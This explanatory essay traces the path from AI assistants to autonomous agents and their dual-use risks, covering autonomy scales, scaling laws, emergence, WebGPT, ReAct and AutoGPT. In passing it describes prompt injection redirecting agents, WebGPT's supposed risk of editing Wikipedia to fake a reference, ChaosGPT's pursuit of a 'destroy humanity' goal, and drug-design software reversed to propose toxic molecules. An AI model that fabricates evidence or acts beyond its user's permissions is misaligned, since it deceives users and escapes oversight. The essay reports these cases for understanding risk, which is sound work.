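# From generative AI assistants to agents that work across many domains, and their dual-use risks

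## What assistants, agents, autonomy and dual use mean

A generative AI assistant is a computer system that answers a person's requests in text, code, images or speech. It uses a generative model, which is software that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and produces new material from them. In an AI agent, the model also chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using other software and responding to the results. ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in late 2022, began as an assistant. By 2026 its users could also connect it to their files, a web browser or a program that runs code.

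The abilities that make these systems useful can also make them dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, points out that systems able to write working software also help people create malware. This problem is called dual use, and it predates AI by decades.

Suppose someone types "find me a cheaper energy contract". An answering system replies with text that explains how tariffs work and perhaps lists a few suppliers, and leaves the person to compare, apply and cancel. If it gets a price wrong, the person will probably notice on the supplier's own page. A second kind of system can read the household's bills and search a comparison site, but it asks permission before every step, such as opening last year's bills, sending the address to a supplier or signing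 an offer. The person can stop it at any of those points, though after many requests they may well start approving them without reading. A third kind finds a tariff, signs the contract and cancels the old one without asking, then reports an hour later that the household has a new supplier. If the old contract carried an exit fee, the household now owes it.

All three could run on the same model. They differ in the scaffold, the software around the model that runs its loop of actions, and in the permissions people grant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that autonomy, memory and access to resources depend on the larger system around the model, and that nobody can infer them from the model's versatility.

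Real designs mix the three. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that books a restaurant. The system asks what food the user wants and when, checks the calendar for clashes, searches the web, offers the user some options and then fills in the restaurant's form. The paper defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that people talk to in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, "across one or more domains", in line with what that user expects. The idea of one system acting in several fields was therefore already present in 2024, and the paper mentions education, research, coaching and financial planning. Because the definition is based on a system's function, a system that sends the wrong email still counts as an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. Its autonomy is limited to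 choosing the steps towards a goal that the user sets.

This makes an advanced assistant a kind of agent, which is awkward because most people also use "assistant" for a chatbot that only answers. Using "assistant" for systems that answer and "agent" for systems that act is clearer, though one product can be either, depending on its settings.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" still has no standard definition, and they compare two companies' versions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that switches an energy contract unsupervised by following a fixed script (fetch the tariffs, take the lowest, sign) would fit OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's,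 because no language model directs its steps. Lassiter and Bent also describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure what the agents could do, and some misjudged when they needed to take over.

### Three properties that can change separately

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey of the tools that developers publish for agents, separates three properties that people often treat as one. Autonomy is how far a system completes a task without outside direction or control. Goal complexity is how well it can break a high-level aim into steps and keep adapting its plan over a long period. The action space is the set of things the system can do in the world.

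A different part of the system determines each of them. Autonomy depends on configuration. If a user turns off the energy agent's setting to ask at every step, its autonomy increases sharply, even though its model and tools stay the same. Stein compares Alexa and Siri, which seek the user's input for most steps, with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which a user can set to work through many steps from a single prompt.

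The action space depends on tools, which are functions the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. Suppose the energy agent again needs a person's approval for each step but also gets a tool for making payments. A wrong step can now cost money, even though the agent is no better at planning. Stein sorts tools by their effect: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as a file or a drone's course.

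Goal complexity depends on the model and its memory. If an agent gets a better model and a better memory, but its tools and the approvals it needs stay the same, it can go from handling "find me a cheaper contract" to handling "keep our energy costs down for the next three years". The second goal requires it to remember when the contract ends, notice when prices change and drop a plan that no longer makes sense. Stein contrasts customer service agents on older models such as GPT-4, which typically handle simple requests and retain nothing from earlier exchanges, with research agents on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which keep their context through long projects.

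Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) also argue, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, that developers choose an agent's autonomy, and that it need not follow from capability. They imagine an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but whose only tool is a calculator. It has high autonomy but can do almost nothing. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback is more capable and less autonomous.

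This is surely right as a matter of definition, but in practice the three probably tend to rise together. Few users want to approve four hundred steps of a three-year plan, so as goals get longer, approvals become more of a nuisance and users turn them off.

Autonomy can be put on a scale in at least two ways. Feng and colleagues rank it by the user's role, which moves from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks autonomy by how much of the program's course the model controls. Its scale has five levels, and the last column here applies each one to the energy request.

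| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | The energy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything | The program displays the model's summary of tariffs |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | How each path works | The model sends the request to "compare tariffs" and not to "report a fault" |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details | What the functions do | The model calls a comparison tool and fills in the postcode and yearly usage |
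| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | The model searches, compares and fills in forms until it judges the job done |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writing and running new code | Nothing, at the limit | The model writes a program to deal with a supplier for which nobody built a tool |

The first four levels of the scale differ in who decides what happens next. At the fifth, the model's action space grows along with its autonomy, because it can make tools that nobody gave it by writing and running its own code.

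The same product can therefore rank differently on the two scales. A programming agent that writes and runs code but must get its user's approval for every command has low autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition. It would be at or near the top of the table, although this is open to debate because Mitchell and colleagues' fuller definition refers to code "beyond predefined constraints". When someone calls an agent highly autonomous, it helps to check which sense they mean.

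### Where "dual use" comes from

"Dual use" is an arms control term for technology that people develop for civilian purposes and that armed forces can also use. During the Cold War, Western governments kept common lists of such goods through a committee called CoCom to stop them from reaching the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 participating states, replaced CoCom in 1996.

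The National Academy of Sciences' *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994), a joint report with the Russian Academy of Sciences, observes that governments often have to restrict and promote the same technology. It adds that much advanced technology is now first used in civilian life, so it is not enough for a government to monitor its weapons laboratories.

European Union law, for example, controls exports of dual-use items, which the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Exporters need permission for items on a list that includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and navigation equipment. They also need permission for unlisted items meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Applicants must name the end user, the country and the end use. These controls rely on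 an identifiable export, a known recipient and a stated purpose.

That assumption held less well in biology, where what spreads is often a published result. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the problem reached policymakers in 2001. Australian scientists had produced a strain of mousepox, a mouse virus, that killed even vaccinated animals. The work might be useful against plagues of mice, but it also raised the fear that someone might try something similar with a related human virus. Later that year, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to US senators and media figures. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died.

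The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after committee chair Gerald Fink, described a "dual use" dilemma in which people can use the same technologies for human betterment or for bioterrorism. The term had shifted from contrasting civilian and military uses to contrasting beneficial and harmful ones, and the harm might now come from a small group or an individual. The committee thought it would be futile to try to restrict physical access to dangerous pathogens and techniques as states restrict fissile material, because the knowledge and equipment had already spread around the world. It also doubted that anyone could draw a categorical line in advance between legitimate and forbidden research.

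Critics said the mousepox paper gave terrorists a blueprint. The committee defended publication, arguing that specialists already knew the methods and that the surprising result gave other scientists a warning and a chance to prepare defences.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, argued that the new label had failed at its main purpose, which was to mark out research that might need extra scrutiny. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* goes further and calls all technologies potentially dual use. That seems hard to deny, since even a kitchen knife is dual use, so calling AI dual use says very little by itself. It is more useful to ask how bad the worst use could be and how much the tool helps with it. Researchers call the second quantity uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the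 resources they would otherwise have.

### One product with no fixed purpose

Most software is built for a specific task, and so was most earlier AI. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe how developers build a task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applicants. The developers start with the task, collect past cases with known outcomes, train the system to reproduce those outcomes, and test it on cases they held back. Everyone knows what the system is for and what counts as a good result.

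Developers train a general-purpose language model differently, by having it predict missing words across an enormous body of text. The model forms an internal representation of language, which people then use for tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. The EU's AI Act accordingly defines such a model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider puts it on the market.

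The product's uses are still open when the developer finishes it. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents, help screen job applicants and debug code for different customers. Wang and colleagues point out that each use carries its own risks. Stories may include unsuitable material, legal documents may contain invented facts or leak client secrets, and code may have security holes. Testing is also harder because there is no single task to test against. It is also unclear what the model's provider would write under "end use" on an export form.

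Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should focus on how models are used and the effects of that use, rather than on models' technical specifications. This advice works well for hiring or lending, which regulators already watch, but less well when the use is a crime and the user is hiding it.

Tools are a second source of generality in agents. Stein distinguishes narrow tools, such as one that can only send a particular cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as control of a web browser or the ability to run any code. An energy agent with a browser can reach the comparison site and, given the right passwords, the bank. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines generality as the range of roles, contexts and tasks in which an agent works effectively. It treats this as distinct from goal complexity, and an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other.

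As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions, the claim that AI is a complete break with the past is difficult to sustain, because automated planning, learning from feedback and self-copying software all have long histories. The paper highlights how broadly people can reuse what a model has learned, and how easily they can connect the model to tools and organisations.

### Misuse, and harm nobody asked for

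An energy agent could cause harm in two ways. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. For example, a fraudster could give it strangers' names and addresses and have it open accounts. The system could also cause harm that nobody asked for. An honest customer might ask for the cheapest contract and end up with one whose price doubles in January, because the agent took "cheapest" to mean cheapest this month. This second kind of harm includes plain mistakes as well as misalignment, the term for cases in which a system pursues something other than what people intended.

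Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use from malfunctions in much the same way. They add systemic risks, such as effects on employment, which come from wide adoption rather than any single failure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible and arrives at similar groups.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A model that refuses criminal requests does not protect the honest customer, whose request was legitimate. Approval steps may protect that customer, but they will not stop the fraudster, who will approve everything. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a case without malice, in which a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for other users. That company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose agent is responsible.

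Some cases fall in between. A stranger can put text on a web page that an agent treats as an instruction, redirecting the agent even though its owner meant no harm. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Who Owns This Agent?* classes it as unintentional harm, because the paper classifies by the operator's intent. Stein discusses it under misuse, because there is an attacker. Stein's choice seems better, since somebody intended the harm, but either is defensible, so two counts of AI incidents can put the same event in different categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into any one category.

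Greater autonomy makes both accidents from misread instructions and serious misuse more likely, according to Gabriel and colleagues. The damage depends heavily on the agent's action space. An agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its user, as Stein notes, but it cannot delete a company's database. Agents with more powerful tools have already done that by mistake.

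## 2020 to 2022: one model for many domains, with abilities nobody specified

In 2020 language models could only produce text, but they could already produce useful text on many subjects. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which translated between languages, answered trivia questions, unscrambled words and added three-digit numbers without separate training for any of these tasks.

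Like other general-purpose language models, GPT-3 learned by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes of text, up from 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes for its predecessor, GPT-2. Participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from this increase in scale, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

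Training a model to predict text gives it skills because those skills improve its predictions. A model that can add is better at predicting the digits after an equals sign, and one that knows some French is better at predicting how a translated sentence continues. Text from the web covers programming, law, chemistry and most other subjects people write about, so this single objective rewards some competence in all of them. It also rewards knowledge regardless of how people might use it. Learning about toxic doses improves prediction, and the same knowledge could later help a pharmacist or a poisoner.

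Users told GPT-3 what to do through the prompt, the text they typed in. In the "few-shot" setting, Brown and colleagues typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, followed by a new case for the model to complete. The model's parameters stayed fixed. One task was to recover a word with random spaces or punctuation marks inserted between its letters. GPT-3 succeeded about 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% of the time with 100 examples. Brown and colleagues call this ability in-context learning. They suggest that it develops because a passage of training text sometimes repeats the same small task, so picking up the pattern helps the model predict the rest. They leave open whether the model really learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

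Simple memorisation does not explain GPT-3's arithmetic. The model got 80% of three-digit additions right when given a few solved examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 addition problems and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than a failure to recall an answer.

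GPT-3's skills were uneven, and some had obvious uses for deception. It could not reverse the letters of a word, but when about 80 Americans tried to tell its short news articles from human ones, they were right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. For articles from a deliberately bad model, the figure was 86%.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, called such general-purpose systems foundation models because each is unfinished but gives developers a common base to adapt for particular tasks. They describe a history of AI in which people gradually specified less by hand. With machine learning, programmers stopped writing out how to solve a task and let an algorithm infer it from examples. With deep learning, they also stopped choosing which features of the data mattered. With GPT-3, even an ability as general as in-context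 learning appeared although nobody had trained for it or anticipated it. Many products were now built on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could spread to everything adapted from it.

### Human feedback turns a text predictor into an assistant

GPT-3 was awkward to use. When Brown and colleagues gave it the opening of a news article, it often treated the text as a tweet and wrote replies to it. Replies were a reasonable prediction of what might follow on the web, but they weren't what the user wanted. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

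They corrected this in three steps, with a team of 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is often called instruction tuning, and the dataset contained about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer.
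3. The first model responded to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and reinforcement learning adjusted the first model towards higher scores.

Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. So, in these raters' judgment, a modest amount of human feedback made the model more useful than a hundredfold increase in size did.

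InstructGPT also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although the feedback data contained very few examples of either. Ouyang and colleagues were pleased that the model had learned to follow instructions in general, and most users found it more useful as a result. But it also meant that a person with a harmful aim no longer needed much skill at writing prompts to get information from the model.

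OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its launch post called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and said it could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and reject inappropriate requests (OpenAI, 2022). ForkLog reported in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT, a chatbot designed for dialogue* that human trainers had written sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI made ChatGPT free to get users' feedback on its strengths and weaknesses, and within two months it had 100 million monthly users.

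### The loss is predictable

One thing about these models was easy to know in advance. The standard measure of a language model's error is its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that with enough data the loss followed a simple power law:

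L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant, about 88 trillion, whose value depends on how the software splits text into tokens. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by 5%. Similar laws held for the amount of data and for compute, the total amount of calculation used in training.

For example, the formula gives a loss of about 2.3 for a model of GPT-2's size (1.5 billion parameters) and about 1.6 for one of GPT-3's size (175 billion). This means that the typical probability (a geometric mean) the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 10% to about 20%.

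The formula cannot hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss to zero, and no model can predict text perfectly when a sentence could continue in several ways. The usual general form therefore includes a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C can be model size, data or compute, L∞ is the floor, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to their results. If one subtracts the floor and puts both axes on a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α. Researchers can fit the line to small, cheap models and extend it to a large one. The book-length treatment of such laws is cautious, though, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes them as local empirical models, since the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

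A company can use such a line to decide whether a larger training run is worth the money, but not to predict whether the larger model will be able to add numbers.

### Particular abilities are not

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) centers on the claim that overall loss falls predictably with scale, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. On three-digit addition, every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1%. The version with 13 billion scored 8%, and the one with 175 billion scored 80%. Ganguli and colleagues attribute such jumps to each task being a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on one task can change quickly while the average changes smoothly. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than conditions on a particular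 day.

They thought the combination was dangerous because the predictable part attracts investment and the unpredictable part makes the consequences of that investment hard to foresee. An ability in a finished model can also go unnoticed for a while, until somebody types the right input. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, ran on a version of GPT-3 with extra training for that purpose. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, so a product that looked narrow gave access to everything in the general model.

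In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar jumps. They called an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones lack it. Bommasani and colleagues used the term more broadly, for any behaviour that arises from training without anyone building it in.

One of their cases shows that even a model's developers can badly misjudge what it lacks. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was to blame and suggested trying a different one. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same broad design. PaLM did not score well above chance at 62 billion parameters, but it did at 540 billion, which showed that the design was adequate with enough scale.

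### How much of the jump comes from the scoring?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that abilities may only seem to emerge suddenly because of how answers are scored. Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer and gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

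| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer fully right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that gets each token right 50% of the time would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to have no ability. Raising that accuracy from 90% to 99% raises the score from 35% to 90%. Someone who saw only the middle column would report a sudden jump, even though the number of wrong tokens had fallen steadily.

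Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models. When they scored the same arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps turned into smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the small models performed above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two measures, both all-or-nothing.

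The argument works rather well for Ganguli and colleagues' addition example. If a three-digit sum needs three correct digits, then scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to under 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. That is still a large improvement, but the model also grew enormously, and the hockey stick is mostly gone. (The calculation is rough, since errors aren't really independent and one token may contain several digits.)

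Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that strict scoring could hide gradual progress, and found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss was improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. When they scored Google's LaMDA models with a measure based on the probability given to each option, those jumps disappeared too.

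Later work suggests that this explanation doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two broad knowledge tests to evaluate snapshots of models saved during training. Performance rose sharply only once the loss fell below a threshold, even on the continuous measures that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one much better than the other, even under a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuous behaviour under continuous measures.

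Schaeffer and colleagues probably explain much of the original evidence, particularly the arithmetic, but probably not all of it.

### What stays hard to predict either way

Even if they were right about everything, it wouldn't follow that anyone could forecast what the next model will be able to do, because people usually care about the all-or-nothing result. A program with one wrong token may not run. If the correct sum is 1,412, an answer of 9,412 has only one wrong digit but is off by 8,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may be finding the smooth measure only in hindsight, after they have seen the jump on the natural measure and know where to look.

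Long answers also magnify small errors in a forecast. A model with 97% accuracy per token gets a 100-token answer fully correct about 5% of the time, while one with 99% accuracy does so about 37% of the time. A forecaster who underestimated per-token accuracy by two percentage points could therefore mistake a fairly useful system for a nearly useless one.

Whatever measure is used, forecasting an ability also requires a task that tests for it. Nobody could have plotted the curve for in-context learning before somebody thought of testing for it. The same applies to harmful abilities, where it is surely more worrying.

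Researchers have kept trying to forecast performance on the tasks they know about. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that scaling laws for loss are well established, while the literature on specific abilities is much less conclusive. Researchers can improve a forecast by taking many more samples from a small model, which makes a success rate of one in a thousand detectable, or by considering only problems that every model in the comparison has solved at least once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that the second method leaves out the tasks that current models cannot yet do.

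By 2026, the evidence on how well researchers could predict a model's abilities was mixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions, such as when researchers train all the models in the same way. In realistic settings, noisy measures and differences in how developers build their models frequently break this pattern. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a forecasting system that is meant to work without a fixed formula and uses richer information than compute or loss alone, but the paper still describes reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as a challenge.

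Training after the initial text-prediction stage makes this harder. *Prescriptive Scaling* reports that such training can bring out latent abilities, so models with similar amounts of compute can differ widely. Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements increasingly come from this later training and from giving models more compute while they answer. The original scaling laws describe neither. They still predict the loss well, but the loss now determines less of what a finished system can do. Forecasts for agents have also contained errors.

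### A narrow system whose dual use was visible

A case from the same period shows dual use in a system with only one purpose. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to propose molecules that might become drugs. Its software scored each candidate and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological arms control invited the company to speak about how people could misuse such technology. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed one function so that the software rewarded toxicity.

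The run generated designs for 40,000 molecules that the software predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons and new candidates that appeared even more toxic. Nobody made any of them. The run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, as Scientific American reported in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina told the magazine that it felt "a little surreal" because the process was so similar to the company's ordinary work.

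Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the resulting fear unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. This is a fair objection to the more excited headlines. The listed candidates would also still have to be made, and the predictions of their toxicity may be wrong. Urbina and colleagues would presumably reply that the later steps were not well guarded either. They described commercial chemical synthesis as poorly regulated, with few checks on new toxic substances, in a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Evidence on how much AI helps people with those steps came later.

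Reversing the sign of the toxicity score was enough to turn this system from its ordinary use to a dangerous one. Anyone who understood the scoring could see what the reversal would do and could name the experts who ought to assess the danger. Even so, the company's researchers, who had worked in the field for decades, admitted that "the thought had never previously struck us" until the invitation arrived. GPT-3 had no toxicity score to reverse. Its knowledge of chemistry was stored in the same 175 billion parameters as its French and arithmetic, and no conference organiser could have known which specialists to invite.

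## From 2023: models are given tools, memory and goals

GPT-3 could explain how to compare two years of electricity bills, but it could not open the bills. An agent can open them, although the model inside it may still produce only text. Software around the model, called the scaffold, treats some of that text as commands, carries them out and returns the results to the model.

### The loop

The scaffold gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes the next action. The scaffold executes it, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. These steps repeat, usually until the model writes that it has finished or the agent reaches a limit on turns, time or money.

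Suppose a user wants to know whether their household used more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and gives an agent access to a folder of monthly bills.

1. The model requests a list of the files, and the scaffold returns 24 names.
2. The model writes a short program to find the usage on each bill and add up each year. The scaffold runs it and returns 3,120 kilowatt-hours for 2024 and 2,980 for 2025, with a warning that the program could not read the bill for March 2025.
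3. The model writes that the 2025 total is incomplete and that the March bill may be a scanned image. It calls a tool that reads text from images, which returns 275 kilowatt-hours.
4. The model corrects the program, and the new total for 2025 is 3,255.
5. The model answers that usage rose by 135 kilowatt-hours, or about 4%, and ends the task.

If the model had ignored the warning in turn 2, it would have told the user that usage fell. If the program had skipped the March bill without a warning, nothing in the record would have prompted a correction. An agent's ability to recover from errors therefore depends on both the model and whether its tools report their failures.

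The model retains nothing from one turn to the next. It can continue in turn 4 only because the scaffold has sent it the record of the first three turns, and a different model could take over at that point. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold a harness. The harness also assembles the prompts and interprets the model's output.

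### Browsing, reasoning and learned tool calls

OpenAI built an early version of the loop a year before ChatGPT. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. On each turn the model received the question, the visible part of a page and a summary of its earlier steps, and replied with a command to search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage or take some other action. Browsing ended when the model issued a command to stop, reached the limit on actions (100 in the tests) or collected the maximum length of quotations. The model then wrote an answer with references.

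A model trained only on web text would not know these commands, so people demonstrated them by answering about 6,000 questions with the same browser. The team also collected about 21,500 human judgments of which of two answers was better. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

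The WebGPT team wrote that a similar model that could also fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a convincing reference for its own answer. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen that behaviour if the model ever stumbled on it. They thought the risk from WebGPT was very low because it could only send searches and follow existing links, but argued that developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models web access.

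WebGPT went from page to command without writing down any reasoning. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, added that step. In their notation, the agent at step t has a context

c_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, a_(t−1), o_t)

which lists its observations o and actions a so far. The model supplies a policy, π(a_t | c_t), meaning a probability for each possible next action given that context. ReAct enlarges the set of actions to include writing any piece of language, which the paper calls a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the agent and produces no observation. It only joins the context, where it can influence later actions. In the electricity example, the remark in turn 3 that the total was incomplete is a thought.

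Yao and colleagues put one to six worked examples in the prompt of Google's PaLM, rather than training the model for this. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cooling a tomato in a fridge, the best ReAct prompt succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On a simulated shopping site, including thoughts raised the success rate from 30% to 40%, while human experts achieved 60%.

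Access to outside information also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. In a hand-checked sample of failures on a question-answering test, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without looking anything up, but none when it used ReAct. However, ReAct often failed by repeating the same thoughts and actions, and it scored slightly lower overall than reasoning alone.

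*ReAct* may give the wrong explanation for why its method works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the method's performance in ALFWorld to how closely the prompt examples resemble the test tasks, rather than to alternating thoughts and actions. Even replacing words with synonyms could reduce performance. This is hard to reconcile with the drop that Yao and colleagues saw when they removed the thoughts from the same examples. However, they wrote separate examples for each type of household task, and if an agent needs such a close match in its prompt, it is much less general than the headline scores suggest.

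The loop itself has lasted. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), for example, applies it to industrial 3D printing.

Both systems learned their commands from human examples of whole tasks. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way for a model to learn when a tool is useful with only a handful of examples per tool. They used five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. The model first inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text, and software executed them. The researchers then kept a call only if

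L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the model's loss on the following words when it has the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. For example, in the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test," the result of a call that divides 400 by 1,400 just before the percentage makes "29%" easier to predict, so the researchers keep the call. A calendar call there would not help, so they would discard it. They then trained the model on the text with the useful calls included.

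Toolformer had 6.7 billion parameters, yet it beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger, at completing statements with a missing fact. It called the question-answering tool for 98% of these statements. Schick and colleagues allowed only one call per input, because otherwise the model might keep calling tools and never produce an answer. This limit meant that Toolformer could not work through a task like the electricity bills, even though it had learned when to use a tool.

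### AutoGPT and open-ended goals

On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop on whatever goal a user typed in. The model divided the goal into smaller tasks and worked through them using a web browser and file storage. The program became the top trending project on the software site GitHub. People used it for market research and podcast outlines. One user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and tweeted rude remarks about people.

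AutoGPT usually failed at harmless goals too. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the early part of the agent's record dropped out and it repeated work it had already done, sometimes endlessly. It also judged its own results, so if it accepted a false statement in one step, it built the next steps on it. Small error rates compound over many steps, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices a mistake will finish a 50-step task correctly about 8% of the time. Loops were also expensive, because the user paid for the model to read the record again on every turn. At GPT-4's price of 3 cents per thousand input tokens, 50 turns with a record of 8,000 tokens cost $12, not counting the model's output.

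The agents' goals made this worse. An agent writing code gets an error message when its program crashes, but one told to "grow my business" can keep producing plausible documents, such as a mediocre business plan, without ever getting a result that shows it is on the wrong track.

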